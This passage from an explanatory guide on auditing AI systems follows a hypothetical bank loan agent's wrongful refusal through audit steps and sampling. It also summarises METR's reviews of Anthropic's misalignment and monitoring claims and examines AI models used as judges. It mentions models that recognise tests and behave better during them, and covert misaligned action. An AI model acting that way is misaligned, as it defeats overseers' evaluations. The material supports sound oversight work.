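| Outputs only | Read refusal letters and submit test applications | Whether the agent refuses at a cover ratio of 1.18, and whether another postcode changes the result | Which policy version the agent retrieved |
| Logs and documents | Compare the agent's log with the accounts and the policy register | The refusal relied on version 6 and should have been a referral | Anything nobody recorded |
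| Model internals | Study the calculations behind an output | Whether a detail such as nationality affects the decision inside the model | Which policy was in force |
| Staff | Interview people and ask for missing documents | Why nobody withdrew version 6 | Whether people remember correctly, unless a record confirms it |

An auditor can reach a serious finding without access to the model. Verma and colleagues cite an audit of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which found systemic bias against defendants of colour. ProPublica compared the tool's scores with later arrests and did not need the formula. The tool's developer defended it using a different measure of fairness. Access to the model would not have settled that dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which measure of fairness to use.

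The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. For the loan refusal, logs and documents are enough, and studying the model's weights would add nothing about version 7. A claim about a model's future behaviour requires more access, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

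In October 2026, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. That seems right for the bank too, since an auditor who can read every log but does not know how lending policies take effect could easily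 miss the fault.

### Six steps for one disputed refusal

Suppose an external auditor takes up the applicant's complaint in August. Before opening the file, the auditor writes down the criterion, and then works through six steps:

1. Select the case and note why. A complaint brought this refusal to the auditor, so it is not evidence of how often the agent is wrong.
2. Check that the record is complete. The auditor recalculates the hash chain and compares the result with the fingerprint the bank sent out in January. The auditor then matches the agent's log with the accounts system, the policy library's own list of searches and the refusal letter.
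3. Trace each statement to its source. The cash flow and the debt service match the accounts. The threshold of 1.25 comes from version 6, and the record of changes has no entry for its withdrawal.
4. Rerun the case. The January model is no longer available, and the current one refers the application every time. But the auditor also searches the live library and finds version 6 still there, so the fault could return whenever the agent words its search differently.
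5. Apply the rule. At 1.18, version 7 requires a referral, so the refusal was wrong.
6. Report the finding, the evidence and its limits, and what the bank has to repair.

The order matters most at the second step. If the bank sent a letter with no matching log entry, the auditor cannot trace the refusal and reports the missing entry as the finding.

The report can be short. It should state that the agent refused application 4127 under version 6 although version 7 required a referral, and that the auditor could not rerun the January model. The bank should then send the application to an underwriter, remove version 6 and look for other applicants with the same problem. The bank should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor must control the final wording.

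### A sample for thousands of refusals

The auditor needs a sample to estimate how many other applicants the agent wrongly refused. Suppose the agent refused 12,000 applications in the first half of the year. The auditor picks 300 at random, checks each one against version 7 and finds 12 wrong refusals, or 4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 7%, or between 250 and 830 wrongly refused applicants. Halving the width of that interval would take roughly four times as many files.

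Good records allow a much narrower estimate. The log can list every refusal that relied on version 6 although cover was at least 1.10 and below 1.25. Suppose there are 400. All of them were wrong under version 7, and software can confirm the figures. The auditor then samples 300 of the other 11,600 refusals and finds no errors. The highest error rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

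1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 1.0%

or about 115 refusals. The total is therefore between 400 and roughly 515, and the bank knows the names of the 400.

The auditor should draw the sample from the letters the bank sent, because a sample from the agent's log would miss any refusal that wasn't logged. The auditor also has to pick the 300 files at random, because a bank that picked them could leave out those that reveal problems.

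### METR's review of a claim about risk

Few audits of AI companies are public, but METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. One of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Because the review audited a claim about risk rather than a single output, the evidence concerned what the models can do, how they behave in tests and whether Anthropic would notice if they misbehaved.

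Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that known misalignment would cause little expected harm, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment.

The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their reasoning does not extend to more capable models, so the conclusion can't be assumed to hold for Anthropic's later releases.

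METR had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring more than METR did, and would have had no way of knowing that.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto weakens the evidence a little, because the public sees only the reviews that the company allows.

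An earlier METR review, published in May 2026, shows why an auditor should judge a conclusion separately from the case for it. Anthropic had argued in a report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about the use of its models, in which METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". The sample was also small and the answer options too coarse. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The bank's auditor could face the same situation if the log of a refusal were missing but the accounts and the policy register showed that the refusal was right.

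### More access can mean less published evidence

METR's access has varied between reviews. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For a review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

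In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much deeper examination, this time of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. The public knows about the redactions because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether important findings depended on what it removed.

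The access still made a difference. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

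METR's October review had no redactions but was based on little access. The November assessment was based on extensive access, but most of its best evidence was redacted. When an auditor has deeper access, the public has to trust the company less and the auditor more, so the auditor's independence becomes more important.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the nonprofit METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

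Anthropic replies in effect that independence is one of its conditions, since evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR's reviews are also more critical than a friendly reviewer would probably write. This answers the suspicion of favouritism well, but not the objection about authority, because Anthropic still sets the terms of access.

An audit would be harder to cancel if the law required it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois has become the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, starting in 2028. The duty falls on developers, so the loan applicant would not get an audit of the bank.

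### AI systems as auditors

Nobody can read 50,000 outputs a day, so organisations also use language models to audit other models. Anthropic included a review by its own model, Claude, in the misalignment section of its risk report. The review may have been useful for finding gaps, but a company's model is not independent of the company.

A model that audits also has to give reliable reasons for its verdicts. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) tested this on two simulated human resources tasks, writing performance reviews and career statements. Four set-ups of a judging model answered yes-or-no questions about whether each text followed its instructions, and justified each answer. Shergadwala repeated the judgements and calculated the share of runs that gave the most common verdict and, separately, the share that gave the most common reason.

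Suppose a judge checks ten times whether a text stays within 200 words. It answers "yes" every time, but it counts 155 words in four runs and a different total in each of the other six. The verdict is the same in 100% of runs, while the most common word count given as the reason appears in 40%.

| What the judge checked | Agreement of verdicts | Agreement of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, such as the number of words | Above 99% | As low as about 19% |
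| Tone and style | Above 99% | 35% to 83% |
| Whether specific items appear | Above 99% | Above 90% |

The measure is strict, since it puts counts of 155 and 156 in different groups even though the difference doesn't matter under a limit of 200. But a judge that miscounts like this would be unreliable on a text of 199 words, and its consistent verdicts on shorter texts would not reveal the problem. Shergadwala therefore recommends using ordinary code for everything it can check and a model only for questions of meaning.

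The study also excluded conditional instructions, such as "if the employee is eligible, mention promotion". A judge that sees only the finished text cannot tell whether the writer omitted something correctly or by mistake. Lending policies consist almost entirely of conditional rules, so a model that audits refusals needs the applicant's figures as well as the letter.

A harder task for an AI auditor is finding out why an agent failed. Galeone and colleagues (November 2026) measured how much their financial agent's score drifted between identical runs, then gave 20 failed runs to an AI analyser. It read the record of each run and named the fault and the decisive step. Four other models from three developers then read the same failures without seeing the analyser's answers. One of the four, Claude Opus 5, also judged whether two unlabelled descriptions referred to the same fault.

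| Comparison | Same fault | Decisive step within five recorded events |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser with blind readers | 75 of 80 | 45 of 80 |
| Blind readers with one another | 112 of 120 | 84 of 120 |

The analyser named the fault as well as an independent reader did, but it was worse at locating it. 56% of its locations were close to a reader's, compared with 70% when readers were compared with each other. These comparisons cover only 20 runs, and all the readers were models, so they could share a blind spot. In one case, the analyser and a blind reader judged the test question faulty, and the researchers also thought so for a while. But the record showed that in one run the agent's search had returned the right document and the agent had then used other figures.

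The analyser was also inconsistent. Given the same input twice, it sorted the problems into nine categories the first time and eight the second. It once wrote that correcting a single decision would fix every later calculation, although in another run the agent had made the corrected decision and still failed all eight checks. An auditor should treat such a diagnosis as a suggestion and test it by making the proposed repair and repeating the run.

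Galeone and colleagues used the diagnoses to decide who should fix each failure. They attributed 13 to whoever writes the agent's instructions, 3 to the owner of its tools, 4 to the model and none to the data. The count for data is zero because of how they defined the categories. In one run, the agent opened a 2024 company filing although the 2025 filing was in the same search results. They counted this as a fault in the instructions because the remedy was to tell the agent to check the period. Blind readers who had not seen that rule blamed the model in 66 of 80 judgements.

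The bank would have the same choice with version 6. Whoever writes the prompt could tell the agent to check effective dates, or whoever runs the library could remove the old policy. The bank should do both, and an audit report that named only one owner could leave part of the fault unfixed.

### Audits that reassure without testing

Verma and colleagues quote the scholar Brian Pentland, who in 1993 described auditing as a way to turn something untrustworthy into "a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with". Critics worry that an audit can reassure people without any real checking. An auditor could confirm that the bank has a logging policy, a trained overseer and a signed risk assessment without examining a single refusal. Gyges goes further, arguing that Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

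Even a limited review can be useful. METR found both the miscounted survey answer and the weak monitoring mostly by reading documents. A document review can also catch faults that no sample of outputs would explain, such as having no one responsible for withdrawing old policies. But it cannot establish that the agent's decisions were right, and the reviewers should state this in their report.

The bank can also test the auditor. With the supervisor's knowledge, it could plant altered refusals among the files and count how many the auditor catches. If the auditor catches only half, a clean result from 300 files would rule out only error rates above about 2%, instead of 1%, because the auditor would also miss half of any real errors. The same test works for an AI auditor, and the bank should repeat it whenever the auditing model changes.
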